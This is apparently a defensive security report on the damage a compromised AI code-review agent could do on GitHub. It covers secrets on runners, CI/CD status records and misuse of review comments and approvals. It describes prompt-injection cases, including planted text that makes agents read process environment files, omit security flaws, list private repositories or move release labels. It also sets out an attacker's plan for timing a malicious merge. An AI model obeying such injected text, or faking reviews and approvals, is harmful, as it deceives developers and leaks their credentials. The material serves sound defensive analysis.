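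To keep the file out of repositories, Claude Code adds it to the developer's personal list of files for Git to ignore. That list stays on the developer's machine, so it does not protect copies of the project elsewhere. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, said that the company was considering ways to remove secrets from saved commands and that people had checked in the public copies by hand. But in 539 of the 1,105 repositories Apiiro traced, commits that named Claude as co-author had changed the file.

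A compromised agent can read a secret even if no public copy exists. On a developer's laptop, it can read the file where Claude Code saved the secret. A compromised review agent can read the secret if anyone has committed it to the private repository under review.

### Environment variables and leftovers on the runner

Programs on a runner commonly receive secrets as environment variables, which are named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. The agent usually needs at least one secret, the key for calling its language model. It may get others because the workflow's author set them for the whole job instead of only for the step that uses them. The agent needs a tool that can run a command or inspect its own process to read these secrets, but it doesn't need any GitHub permission.

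A program normally passes its environment variables to any program it launches. GitGuardian (2026) describes how Amazon's Q Developer extension for Visual Studio Code exposed credentials this way. The extension started the MCP servers listed in a project's configuration file without asking, and each server inherited live cloud credentials from the developer's environment. Opening a hostile project could therefore give its author those credentials. The security company Wiz disclosed the flaw in June 2026, and Amazon has fixed it.

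A compromised agent may also be able to read credentials left by earlier steps in its job, because all steps of a GitHub Actions job normally share one machine. By default, GitHub's checkout action stores the job token on the runner so that later steps can use Git without supplying it again, and deletes the token when the job ends. A step that logs in to a cloud provider or a registry may also write a credentials file for later steps to use. If the agent runs after these steps under the same account, it can open the files without special access, even though nobody meant to give it the credentials.

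The Shai-Hulud 2 attack of November 2025 gives some idea of how many secrets such machines hold. Malware hidden in npm packages searched each machine that installed them for secrets. GitGuardian rescanned the data taken from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets. At least 3,760, about 11 percent, still worked when GitGuardian analyzed them. On average, each live secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so removing it from one file would rarely have been enough. Of the machines, 59 percent were CI/CD runners, not personal computers.

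About 30 percent of the machines held more than ten secrets, and 5 percent held more than 100. The malware ran only where someone had installed an infected package, so the machines are not a random sample. GitGuardian considers its totals conservative because the malware did not search agents' memory folders or code editors' caches.

An agent can search for secrets itself. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a build tool, used AI command-line tools already installed on developers' machines to look for secrets. The attackers collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines.

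### Logs and build artifacts

Operators often let a review agent read build logs to explain why a test failed. On GitHub, the `actions` scope grants access to the logs of private repositories, and anyone with an account can read those of public ones. Logs contain secrets when a program prints its settings or includes a password in an error message. GitHub masks the secrets it recognizes, but it can miss one that a program has reformatted. An agent's records of its own work may also hold credentials. In March 2026, Expert Insights' *AI Coding Agents Can Be Tricked Into Leaking Your GitHub Tokens* reported that researchers at the security company BeyondTrust had recovered GitHub access tokens from the container logs and task history of AI coding agents.

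Build artifacts include installable packages and container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. An agent with read access to packages can download them, and it may need that access to install the company's own libraries. The artifacts contain secrets when the build copies a configuration file that holds them along with the code.

GitGuardian examined self-hosted servers that their owners had unintentionally left open to the internet. It found 23,000 secrets in container images, of which 15 percent were valid, and 57,000 in repositories on GitLab, another code-hosting system, of which 12 percent were valid. Among cloud credentials alone, 60 percent of those in images and 47 percent of those in repositories were valid. GitGuardian concludes that secrets closer to production are more likely to work. These rates could be too high for a well-run company, because owners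 who leave a server open by accident may be careless in other ways. Still, the difference between images and repositories is a reason to check images even when the source code is clean.

### The least restricted tool

An operator may hide a secret from one of the agent's tools but leave it readable through another. In June 2026, Microsoft described such a case involving `claude-code-action`, Anthropic's GitHub action for Claude Code.

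The action gave the agent a Bash tool for running shell commands and a Read tool for opening files. Anthropic had anticipated that an adversary might use the shell to get the runner's secrets. When people without write access could trigger the workflow, the action automatically removed secrets from the environment of Bash commands, and it supported a sandbox for them. The Read tool ran outside the sandbox, in the agent's main process, whose environment still contained the key for Anthropic's models and possibly other credentials. Linux makes a process's environment variables available as a file, so the Read tool could read them.

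Microsoft's researchers tested this in a lab with the Bash tool's protection switched on. They planted text in the material under review that led the agent to open that file, and the Read tool returned the key. They reported the problem on 29 April 2026, and on 5 May Anthropic released a version in which the Read tool refuses to read some system files. Microsoft had seen prompt injection attempts against AI workflows in public repositories, but it did not report that anyone had used this flaw outside the lab.

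If S(t) is the set of secrets that tool t can read, the agent as a whole can read the union over all its tools:

S(agent) = S(t₁) ∪ S(t₂) ∪ … ∪ S(tₙ)

Removing a key from S(Bash) does not change the union if the key is still in S(Read), because the agent can read any secret that at least one of its tools can read. A shell makes many of the other tools redundant only if it has at least as much access as they do, and in this case it had less. An analyst therefore has to check each secret against every tool, including those that seem harmless because they cannot execute or change anything.

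The inventory should also include Anthropic's fix. Microsoft says it blocks the Read tool from opening certain files, which is different from moving the tool into the sandbox. If the key is still in the main process, the fix protects it only if the list of blocked files is complete.

The researchers first had an AI model probe the running system from outside for an hour, but it found nothing. They found the gap after giving a model the action's code and directing its analysis themselves, which is closer to how an analyst would compare the tools one by one.

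### How to weigh a secret

An inventory may list dozens of credentials, and most of them may be harmless. Four questions help to sort them: whether the secret is live, what it unlocks, how long it lasts, and whether anyone would notice its use. The answers for the payment company might look like this:

| Secret | Live? | What it unlocks | How long it lasts | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
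| Job token | Yes | The payment repository, within the token's scopes | Until the job ends | Probably not, since the agent uses it anyway |
| Deploy key for repository B | Yes | Reading and changing the deployment scripts | Until someone revokes it | Changes would appear in B's history |
| Cloud key | Yes | Whatever the release job may do in the cloud account | Until someone replaces it | Only if somebody monitors the account |
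| Key for the language model | Yes | Use of the model at the company's expense | Until someone replaces it | Perhaps, from the bill |
| Password for a deleted test database | No | Nothing, unless someone reused it | Already useless | There is nothing to notice |

GitGuardian argues against ignoring credentials just because a scanner cannot confirm that they are live. This is partly in its own interest, since it sells detectors for credentials that automatic checks cannot test. Of 1.3 million such secrets in its data, it rated 17,000 as critical and another 80,000 as high risk. The argument is sound for an agent inside a company's network. A scanner on the public internet cannot test the password of an internal database, but an agent on a self-hosted runner may be able to log in with it. A worst-case estimate should therefore count such a password as live.

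The access a secret grants matters more than the number of secrets. The 1,379 secrets in current copies of the Claude Code settings file included 379 database passwords, 23 keys for Amazon's cloud, and 122 "service role" keys for Supabase, a database service. Service role keys bypass the rules that limit which table rows each user may see. GitGuardian found more than 180 leaked secrets in public workspaces of OpenClaw, an AI assistant. One, a token for the note-taking service Notion, gave access to a healthcare company's entire corporate documentation.

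Leaked credentials often keep working for years. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64 percent still worked in January 2026. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* cites a median of 94 days to deal with a secret leaked in a public repository, from Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report. The two figures cannot describe the same group of secrets, because if owners had dealt with half of GitGuardian's sample within about three months, no more than half could still have worked years later. Verizon's median may cover only the leaks that somebody eventually fixed.

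At the other extreme, GitHub revokes the Copilot coding agent's token as soon as its session ends, so an attacker has to use it while the agent is still working. A short lifetime helps less if the credential can create others, because an attacker with a cloud key that expires in an hour may need only a few minutes to create a permanent one.

The fourth question is the hardest to answer from a list of permissions. Ganesan points out that services often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person whose credential it uses. Microsoft recommends alerts for requests from new addresses, sudden increases in traffic and calls the workflow has never made. Such alerts are more likely to catch a thief who uses the key on another machine than an adversary who works through the agent on its usual runner. Some companies also plant decoy credentials, called honeytokens, which nobody has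 a legitimate reason to use. Any attempt to use one raises an alarm, but an adversary who happens to pick only real keys won't trigger it.

### Does secret scanning already solve this?

Many companies already scan their code for strings that look like credentials, and GitHub's push protection blocks many common kinds before they reach a repository. The number of secrets per public repository has stayed about the same for several years, and GitGuardian thinks push protection is probably part of the reason. A company that scans every change and its full commit history leaves fewer secrets for a compromised agent to find.

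Scanners miss many secrets. Apiiro ran two widely used ones, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 settings files in which it had found secrets. Gitleaks flagged 564 files and TruffleHog flagged 643. Together they caught 907, or 81 percent, and missed 215. Apiiro sells a competing product and chose the sample, so the exact rates may favor Apiiro. Still, a plausible reason for the misses is that scanners are good at recognizing the fixed formats of providers' keys, whereas a password inside a saved command can look like any other word.

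Scanners also search only the places they are configured to search. In GitGuardian's 2025 data on internal leaks, 28 percent of incidents were entirely outside code, in places such as chat messages and tickets. These incidents were more often critical than leaks found only in code. The payment company's agent could read some of these leaked secrets if it had a tool for searching the ticket system.

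Scanning what the agent writes is a last line of defence, and it has a similar weakness. In Microsoft's test, GitHub's scanner did not recognize the key in the form the agent printed it. Even when a scanner finds a secret, somebody still has to revoke it, and many owners put this off because they do not know which systems would stop working without it.

The cloud key on the payment company's runner is there deliberately, because the release job needs a live key. An agent that shared the runner's environment could read it even if a scanner had checked every file and the full history and correctly reported that the repository was clean.

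## What could build and deployment status tell an attacker?

A repository with no readable secrets can still reveal how a company checks its code. The CI/CD system records what it built, which tests failed and when each release went out, and many coding and review agents can read these records. An attacker who controls such an agent could use them to find where the company's checks are weakest.

### Why agents can read it

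An agent that proposes a fix needs a way to check whether it works. In February 2025 the security company Aikido expanded its AutoFix app's permissions to include read access to checks and GitHub Actions. If a fix breaks a build, AutoFix can now fetch the output and use it to correct the fix. Test results are also useful to a review agent, since a failed test may point to a line that deserves a comment.

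Operators may have to grant more access than they want. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, the Claude GitHub App can read commit statuses and can read and write check results and Actions data, including run histories and logs. The app serves several Claude products, and GitHub does not let customers accept only some of its permissions. A company that wants just the Claude action can create its own app with access to code, issues and pull requests only. GitHub Agentic Workflows has a `read-all` setting that grants every standard read scope, including deployments, and that GitHub describes as useful for inspection workflows.

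GitHub also sends some of this data to a language model automatically. If Copilot Autofix is on, the model receives information about any alerts that code scanning raises in a pull request and drafts fixes for them, according to GitHub's *Triaging code scanning alerts in pull requests*.

### What each record reveals

| Record | What it contains | What an outsider could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Commit status | A result for one commit, the time, and usually the name of the service that reported it | Which tests and scanners run, and which seem to be missing |
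| Check result | A result, sometimes with annotations on particular lines | Which tests fail, and which kinds of flaw a scanner notices |
| Run history | Past runs, with the result of every job and step | How reliable the tests are, when scheduled scans run, and when people repeat failed jobs |
| Job log | The text that a job's programs printed | Software versions, server names and sometimes secrets |
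| Deployment record | The environment, times and result, with optional links | When releases happen and what internal systems are called |
| Security-scan alert | A suspected flaw, its location and its severity | Which known flaws nobody has fixed |

The name of the reporting service is often the most informative part of a commit status. The sample response in GitHub's *REST API endpoints for commit statuses* includes the names of a build server (Jenkins) and a security scanner (Brakeman). An outsider could search a project's statuses for the usual scanners and note which never appear. A missing name is weaker evidence than a listed one, because a scanner can run without posting a status.

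A pull request can pass GitHub's code-scanning check and still have warnings, because by default the check fails only if it finds a problem rated error, high or critical. Anyone who can read the repository can see the annotations on a pull request, but only people with write permission can see the summary of all alerts, according to GitHub's *Assessing code scanning alerts for your repository*. Unfixed flaws in the existing code are therefore harder to see than flaws in a proposed change.

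GitHub deletes a deployment's earlier statuses after 90 days but keeps its current one, so an attacker could work out a release schedule from records much older than that. Deployment records can also contain system names. A sample in GitHub's *デプロイの状態用の REST API エンドポイント*, the Japanese edition of its documentation, includes the name of the production environment and the address of a machine in a fictional company's lab.

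### Five facts about one release

Suppose a compromised agent reads several months of these records for the payment repository, and its adversary learns five things:

1. A security scanner reports on changes to most of the code, but never on changes to the refund module.
2. The refund module's tests fail in about one run in four, and usually pass when somebody repeats the run.
3. The company releases to production on Fridays at about 4 p.m.
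4. A thorough scan of the whole repository runs late on Sunday night.
5. Nobody repeats a failed job between Friday evening and 9 a.m. on Monday.

Each of these facts would probably carry little risk if disclosed alone, but together they suggest where and when a bad change would be least likely to attract attention. No scanner would check the refund module for flaws before a merge, and a developer who saw a failed test might blame the module's usual unreliability. If the change were merged shortly before the Friday release, it would be in production for more than two days before the thorough scan began. Even if that scan found the flaw, it might be Monday morning, 65 hours after the release, before anyone acted on the result.

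Some of these inferences could be wrong. The missing scanner might report to another system, and an engineer on call at the weekend might respond to alarms without rerunning any jobs. The attacker would still have to get the change past a reviewer. But the records would spare the attacker a lot of guessing. Hiding them would not improve the poor checks on the refund module.

### Public and private repositories

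On a public repository, much of this information is available to everyone. GitHub lets people read commit statuses and check runs without logging in. A compromised agent there gives an attacker little new information except records that GitHub restricts further, such as the full list of security alerts.

On a private repository, an outsider normally sees none of it. What the agent adds depends on who the adversary is. If V(x) is the set of records that x can read, then:

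records gained through the agent = V(agent) ∖ V(adversary)

The contractor may already have read access to the payment repository, which is enough to view run histories and logs, according to GitHub's *Viewing workflow run history*. In that case, the contractor would gain little by taking over the agent. An attacker with no access could gain access to every record the agent can read if their text reached it through a customer's bug report.

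*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested a related kind of disclosure on live GitHub workflows. It grouped its attacks by the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of adversaries' methods, in which "Discovery" means learning about a system after getting into it. The three Discovery attempts used the same attack on three workflows. The text of an issue asked for what looked like a routine diagnosis, and the attack counted as successful if the agent listed the owner's private repositories in a public reply.

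The workflow built on Cline, an open-source coding agent, disclosed the list of repositories in all five runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The Claude and Gemini workflows, each tested with three models and five runs per model, never disclosed it. These results do not show whether the model or the workflow caused the difference. GPT-4o mini was an old, small model by 2026, but the Cline workflow also accepted requests from anyone who mentioned the agent in a comment and did not restrict the agent's tools. The workflow presumably also had a credential that covered more than one repository, since a normal job token could not have listed the others.

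With only five runs per model, the success rates are very uncertain. Isbarov and colleagues calculate that zero successes in five is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43 percent, and five in five with a rate as low as 57 percent. They measured whether agents disclosed repository names, but did not test whether an agent would reveal test results or release times. The Cline result does show that an agent can give a list of private resources to a stranger who asks for it in an issue.

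### Pass or fail marks and full logs

A pass or fail mark reveals very little, but a log contains whatever the job's programs printed, which can include secrets. In March 2025, attackers redirected many version labels of `tj-actions/changed-files`, a GitHub action that lists the files a change affects, to malicious code. When a workflow ran the action, this code searched the runner's memory for secrets, encoded them and printed them in the log.

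*Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists access keys, GitHub personal access tokens, npm tokens and private RSA keys (a type of encryption key) among the secrets the attack could disclose. CISA told affected organizations to replace exposed secrets immediately. It also thought that an earlier compromise of another action, `reviewdog/action-setup`, might have made the attack possible. That action carried malicious code for just under two hours on 11 March. The code also wrote secrets to workflow logs, according to *CVE-2025-30154 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database.

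More than 23,000 repositories used the `tj-actions` component, according to OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), a copy of GitHub's reviewed advisory. Far fewer leaked anything, because a repository was exposed only if it ran the malicious version while it was available, on 14 and 15 March. GitGuardian found 1,104 workflow runs in public repositories in that period, of which 276 showed signs of the attack and exposed 603 secrets. The real number may be higher, because owners had deleted the logs of 256 runs before the analysis.

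Of the 603 secrets, 466 were temporary job tokens, which are useful to a thief only until the job ends. The other 137 included cloud keys, personal access tokens and credentials for Docker Hub, a registry of container images. When GitGuardian tested the secrets, it could confirm that only 1 percent still worked. It credits owners with cleaning up quickly, but the expiry of the job tokens probably explains much of the low figure too.

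The attack did not depend on an AI agent. In a public repository, anyone who could open the logs could collect the secrets. In a private one, outsiders could not open the logs, but an agent with permission to read them could have read whatever the malicious action printed. The jobs' pass or fail statuses contained none of the secrets.

An operator can use this difference when setting permissions. Commit statuses and check results have their own scopes, so an agent that only needs to know whether the tests passed doesn't need the `actions` scope, which covers the logs according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for workflow jobs*. An agent that has to repair a broken build usually does need it, because the explanation for the failure is in the log text.

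Attackers can also use logs to manipulate the agent. Isbarov and colleagues examined a workflow that gave raw job logs to Claude so that it could fix failed builds. A contributor can influence what a test prints, and hostile text in an error message led the agent to move a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs. These runs used the repository owner's account. When the researchers tried the attack from an outside fork, the agent never started because GitHub's event data lacked a field that the workflow required. The danger in this case therefore came from people who could already push code to the repository, or anyone who had taken over one of their accounts.

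### How much does status data matter?

There is a good case for treating status marks as low risk. They contain no credentials, reading them changes nothing, and thousands of public projects show theirs to everyone. GitHub offers an access scope that covers commit statuses but not the code. An agent that can read the code may learn little more from the marks, because the workflow files usually name the scanners and give the times of scheduled jobs. In the payment example, an attacker could probably have learned the first and fourth facts from those files. The unreliable tests and the quiet weekends would show up only in the records of actual runs.

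The opposing view is that attackers use such information to prepare. GitGuardian describes the March 2025 compromise as the last step of an attack that began in November 2024. It also suspects that the attackers were after one particular repository, since printing secrets in thousands of logs is a slow way to collect them. Four months is enough time to study a target's release schedule, but GitGuardian does not report that these attackers used build or deployment status.

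There is little direct evidence that attackers use coding agents to gather CI/CD status. *GitInject* comes closest, but it reports only one successful attempt, which targeted a different kind of information. The concern is based mainly on the agent's permissions, which clearly allow it to read these records, and on the reasonable assumption that an attacker would find them useful.

An analyst can rate pass or fail statuses as low risk if the agent can only read them and post comments. The rating should be higher if the agent can also approve or merge changes, because an attacker could then exploit a weak spot as soon as the statuses revealed it. An agent with write access to statuses could also forge the ones reviewers rely on. Full logs should be listed in the inventory of secrets regardless of the agent's other permissions.

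## What harm could a compromised agent do by posting in code reviews?

Suppose the contractor's change contains a flaw that lets a customer claim the same refund twice, and the compromised agent comments that the refund code looks correct. The comment does harm, without altering any code, if a developer who trusts the agent approves the change without reading it closely, or if a program treats the agent's verdict as permission to merge. An adversary who controls the agent gains its reputation as well as its permissions, so the developer may trust a comment they would have given little weight if the contractor had posted it.

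### Seven ways to misuse a review

| Action | Permission it needs | Who relies on the result | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise a bad change | Write access to pull requests | Reviewers and whoever merges the change | Correct the comment, or revert the change after a merge |
| Leave out a finding | None | Anyone who takes a clean review as evidence | Review the change again, if somebody thinks of it |
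| Raise false alarms | Write access to pull requests | The author, who may "fix" working code | Reject the comment and restore the code |
| Resolve or hide other people's comments | Write access to pull requests, perhaps also to code | Reviewers who read only the open discussions | Reopen the discussion |
| Post a misleading link | Write access to pull requests or issues | Anyone who follows the link | Delete the comment, although notifications have already gone out |
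| Approve the change | Write access to pull requests, and settings that let the approval count | GitHub's merge rules, and people who see the approval | Dismiss the approval, or revert the change after a merge |
| Mark a check as passed | Write access to commit statuses or checks | GitHub's merge rules, and people who see the mark | Run the real check again, or revert the change after a merge |

Omitted findings are the hardest of these harms to notice, because a review without warnings looks the same whether the code is sound or the agent left out a flaw. False alarms are easier to see, but in large numbers they can bury a colleague's real objection. Copilot labels each comment High, Medium or Low to help people set priorities. A compromised agent that uses such labels could rate a serious flaw Low and a style issue High.

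The permissions are separate, and many agents need only some of them. AccessLint, which reviews code for accessibility problems, asks for write access to pull requests so it can post reviews, and write access to commit statuses so it can set a pass or fail mark. Extra CODEOWNERS, an app that adds approval rules, uses write access to checks to create and update its own result, according to its documentation page *GitHub permissions and webhook events*.

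On GitHub, the same API call can create a review that comments, approves or requests changes, according to the documentation of Octokit, a library for calling that API. An agent that has only ever commented may therefore hold a token that could also approve. In that case, the agent's program or instructions limit it to commenting, and an analyst who assumes the agent is compromised can't rely on that limit unless a setting or a separate job enforces it.

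### When an agent's approval counts

A repository can require a certain number of approvals before a merge. These approvals must come from reviewers with write or admin permission, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. Whether an agent's approval counts depends on the identity the agent uses.

By default, Copilot's reviews are comments and do not count as approvals. Since 1 September, administrators have been able to let Copilot approve pull requests (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in public preview, and administrators can turn it on for an organization or a single repository. They can also restrict it to certain file paths, so the payment company could let Copilot approve changes to documentation but not to the refund module. GitHub dismisses the approval if somebody pushes new commits.

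Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. This assessment never counts towards merging, but a hurried reader could mistake it for an approval. GitHub's older display made a similar mistake easy because it listed Copilot's approvals among those that counted, although none of them did at the time.

A different setting governs approvals by agents that use the job token. GitHub (2022) introduced it because users could meet the approval requirement without a second person by having a workflow approve their changes. GitHub at first let these approvals count by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. In new organizations, workflows now cannot approve pull requests unless an administrator allows it. OpenSSF rates the permissive setting as a high-severity problem, though its description of the default is out of date for new organizations.

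The same setting controls whether workflows can create pull requests. An administrator who turns it on so that a coding agent can propose fixes also allows job tokens to approve changes. The payment company might turn it on for one agent and forget that the review agent uses a job token too.

An agent with an employee's personal access token can approve pull requests in the employee's name, and the approval counts if the employee has write permission. GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests, but that rule would not block this approval, because the contractor wrote the change. If a developer assigns a task to GitHub's own coding agent, Copilot, that developer's approval of the resulting pull request does not count, and somebody else has to approve it. Teams that allow Copilot to approve changes should check whether it could also approve its coding agent's work without any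 person reviewing it.

A forged approval does the most damage where merging is automatic. GitHub's documentation includes an example workflow that approves Dependabot's pull requests, and describes how to have GitHub merge a pull request once it has the required approvals and has passed the required tests. If only the agent's approval is missing, forging it makes GitHub merge the change without any human action.

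A compromised agent can also misuse requests for changes. If a repository requires reviews, a request for changes from a collaborator with write access blocks the merge until that collaborator approves or somebody dismisses the review. By default, anyone with write access can dismiss a review, so a compromised agent with that access could raise a false objection or remove a security engineer's objection. Main Branch, a newsletter about GitHub, reports that administrators can now name the people and apps allowed to dismiss reviews.

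### Forged check marks

Whoever posts a commit status chooses the label that names the reporting service, such as "ci" or "security". An agent with write access to statuses could therefore post a pass under the security scanner's label, and a reviewer who looks only at the green marks would probably not notice.

An administrator can specify which app a required check must come from. Merge rules can then reject a result from a review agent imitating the scanner, even if the imitation might fool a person. This does not help if the required check is the review agent's own result, because a compromised agent posts that result from the expected app.

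### Have attackers' texts changed verdicts in tests?

Isbarov and colleagues tested whether hostile material in a pull request could corrupt an agent's verdict. The proposed changes contained a deliberate security flaw, and an attack succeeded if the review did not report the flaw. They tried two ways of delivering the material to workflows built on Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini. Five of the six combinations succeeded, each in all five runs. The exception was one of the two attacks on the Claude workflow.

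In a comparison run without the hostile material, Claude reported the flaw, so the model could find it. With the material present, its review still raised other points unrelated to security, so the agent would have appeared to a developer to be doing its job.

The newest Anthropic and OpenAI models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted the more effective of the two attacks, but the newest Google model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not. Isbarov and colleagues do not identify the cause of the difference, and they warn against assuming that the next model will solve the problem. When they repeated the more effective attack with Claude Code on GitLab and Hugging Face, it succeeded in all five runs on each platform.

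A language model scored whether each review had missed the flaw, and the researchers checked every reported verdict themselves. The experiments showed that an outsider could corrupt a review's verdict in the configurations tested. They did not measure how often a developer would have believed the corrupted verdict, because they ended with the review.

### How developers respond to AI comments

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analyzed 278,790 code review discussions attached to particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6 percent of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5 percent of those from people. Between 85 and 87 percent of the discussions started by agents ended after the first comment.

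*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found a similar gap for review tools that run on GitHub Actions. Developers changed the code after 60 percent of valid comments from people, but after 0.9 to 19.2 percent of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. The least experienced developers acted on AI comments at five times the rate of the most experienced.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that look much higher, based on 54,713 agent comments in 341 Python repositories. Developers marked 72.9 percent of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2 percent of those from the coding tool Cursor and 54.8 percent of those from Codex. However, marking a comment as resolved only closes the discussion, and a developer can do that without changing anything. Developers also sometimes accept the agent's point but leave the discussion open, as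 they did in 114 of a sample of 470 open discussions. The period the study covers is also unclear, because its stated cut-off for pull requests, December 2023, is a year before the launch of one of the agents it set out to study.

These measures could become easier to interpret, since GitHub now lets people give a reason when they resolve a Copilot comment. For now, the adoption figures are the better guide to whether a false alarm would lead somebody to change working code. They suggest that most false alarms would fail, but a compromised agent could make success more likely by attaching a ready-made code suggestion to each one. Cynthia and colleagues found that such a suggestion was the strongest predictor that developers would resolve a comment.

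None of these figures measures how developers respond to false reassurance. When a developer acts on a requested change, that leaves a trace, but a comment that reports no problems gives the developer nothing to act on. A developer could ignore five out of six suggestions from an agent and still read the code less carefully whenever the agent reports no problems.

The evidence on that risk is indirect. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers trusted AI suggestions too much, judged code by how plausible it looked, and became less vigilant or approved changes as a formality. It also notes that studies using the same popular dataset have conflicting findings on basic outcomes, such as whether AI-written changes take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes research in which many AI-written pull requests received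 no review, and automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing on the rest. People often directed the agent without reviewing the code independently, in which case the agent's review may be the only one the code receives.

### When another program reads the comment

A comment can also do harm if a second agent with more permissions acts on it. For example, a developer can click "Fix with Copilot" on a Copilot review comment to have the coding agent make the suggested change.

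GitHub drafts an instruction for the developer to complete, and the developer chooses whether the coding agent commits to the same pull request or opens a new one. If the review agent has falsely reported that a check on refund amounts is redundant, the coding agent may delete the check. The review agent can cause this change without write access to the code. The main safeguard is the developer, who may be relying on the review agent to explain the problem.

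Developers sometimes tell an agent to deal with a review comment, as they did in 23 of the 470 open discussions that Cynthia and colleagues sampled. Other systems turn comments into code changes automatically. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an evaluation in which one such system succeeded for up to 31 percent of comments.

A script can also use an agent's output as data, as the labelling job in Google's Gemini example did. Wang and colleagues describe a similar workflow in OpenAI's Codex repository. Both scripts could cause harm while working as designed, because their purpose was to apply the labels they received. The same would be true of a script that starts a deployment when it finds the word "approved" in a review comment. Whether an operator's own scripts read the agent's comments matters more to that operator than how common this dependency is.

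A script can check its input against a short list of permitted values, although a false "approved" would still pass if that value is on the list. A coding agent that reads free text has no such list, so the operator has to limit what the agent can change.

A second agent is a poor check on the first agent's code if one compromise can affect both. Zhong and colleagues found 928 discussions in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 872 of them (94 percent) the agent was reviewing its own work. An adversary who had broken into that agent's vendor could put a flaw in the code and post a favourable review of it.

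### Advisory comment, required check or binding approval

An operator can give the agent's verdict three degrees of force. Let H mean that a person with write permission approves the change, and let A mean that the agent passes it. If the repository requires one approval and the ordinary tests have passed, GitHub allows the merge under these conditions:

| Design | Condition for merging | If the agent passes a bad change | If the agent rejects a good change |
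|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory comment | H | A person still has to approve | A person can ignore the comment |
| Required check | H and A | A person still has to approve | The merge waits until somebody corrects or overrides the check |
| Binding approval | H or A | Nobody else has to approve | A person can approve instead |

The required check adds a condition for merging, so a compromised agent can use it to delay work, including an urgent security fix, but not to get a change past a reviewer who would have refused it. An agent with a binding approval can let a harmful change through, because its approval can replace that of the only person who had to review the change. The table assumes that this agent cannot also block a merge by requesting changes. If it can, it can both delay work and let harmful changes through.

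If a merge requires two approvals and the agent can supply only one, a person has to supply the other, so a compromised agent can't complete the merge alone. A company that wants the agent's approvals to be binding so that it doesn't have to wait for a person may not accept this. Restricting the agent's approvals to low-risk files keeps some of the speed and leaves the refund module to people.

These conditions describe what GitHub enforces and treat H as independent of A. In practice, a reviewer may approve because the agent's check is green. The required check then protects less than the formula implies, even though the rule works as configured.

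### The claim that a comment-only agent is harmless

It is reasonable to argue that a compromised agent that can only comment could do little harm. It cannot merge or change code, everyone can see what it posts, and a person can delete its comments. Developers also reject most AI suggestions. If a team's reviewers read every change as if the agent did not exist, a false comment would do little more than waste some time.

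The claim depends on that independence. Let p₀ be the chance that a reviewer approves a flawed change with no agent involved, and p₁ the chance after an agent has wrongly declared it sound. The added risk from the agent's false reassurance is:

p₁ − p₀

If p₀ were 10 percent and p₁ were 15 percent, the agent would let through one more flawed change for every 20 an adversary submitted. These numbers are illustrative, and the studies of developers' responses do not supply real ones. A company could estimate the difference by giving its own reviewers flawed changes in a trial, half of them with a false all-clear from the agent.

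An agent is not comment-only if its token can submit an approval that counts toward merging, or if a coding agent or deployment script acts on its comments. Even a strictly comment-only agent can reveal secrets in a comment. Attacks can also corrupt the reviews of an agent that cannot merge, as Isbarov and colleagues found when they restricted agents to an advisory role.

A comment-only agent is a sensible choice for the payment company, provided that a person reads changes to the refund module before opening the agent's review. The reviewer then has their own opinion to compare with the agent's verdict.

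## By which routes could private material leave?

A secret could leave the payment company's agent through its comments or through other outputs. How much an adversary could extract depends on which outputs they can see and how much information each one holds.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) defines the trifecta as three properties combined in one agent: it can access private data, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and it can communicate with the outside world. The attacker's text can then lead the agent to fetch the data and send it out. An agent that lacks any one of these properties is not open to this kind of theft.

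To pass a secret to an adversary, a compromised agent needs an exit channel as well as read access. Suppose injected text leads the review agent to open the cloud key, and the job then ends without any output. The company that runs the language model has received the key, because the model had to process it, but an adversary who has not broken into that company does not get it.

A review agent has a route out by design, since it is run to post comments. It also has to read other people's code. An operator could therefore remove only the private data from the trifecta, and in a private repository that includes the code under review. Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely. That is practical for an agent that reviews public code on a runner without valuable secrets, but not for the payment company's agent.

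Blast-radius analysis needs only the private data and exit channels from Willison's list, because an attacker who has stolen the agent's token or broken into its vendor doesn't have to plant text for the agent to read.

Willison names more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks since 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data left. This kind of fix works even if the model still follows the injected text. But users who connect tools from different makers can open a new route that no single vendor can block.

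### What each channel can carry

The table ranks an agent's usual channels by how much data each can carry in one run. The limits are the GitHub Agentic Workflows defaults listed in GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, and operators can change many of them.

| Channel | Default limit | What could leave in one run |
|---|---|---|
| Network request | The firewall's list of permitted destinations | Whatever the runner can send before the job ends |
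| Commit | One pull request | Whole files |
| Files attached to a new issue | Ten files of 1 MB each | About 10 MB |
| Text of a new issue | 65,000 characters | Thousands of keys |
| Choice of one label from a list of eight | One choice (assumed) | 3 bits |
| Pass or fail mark | One mark | 1 bit |

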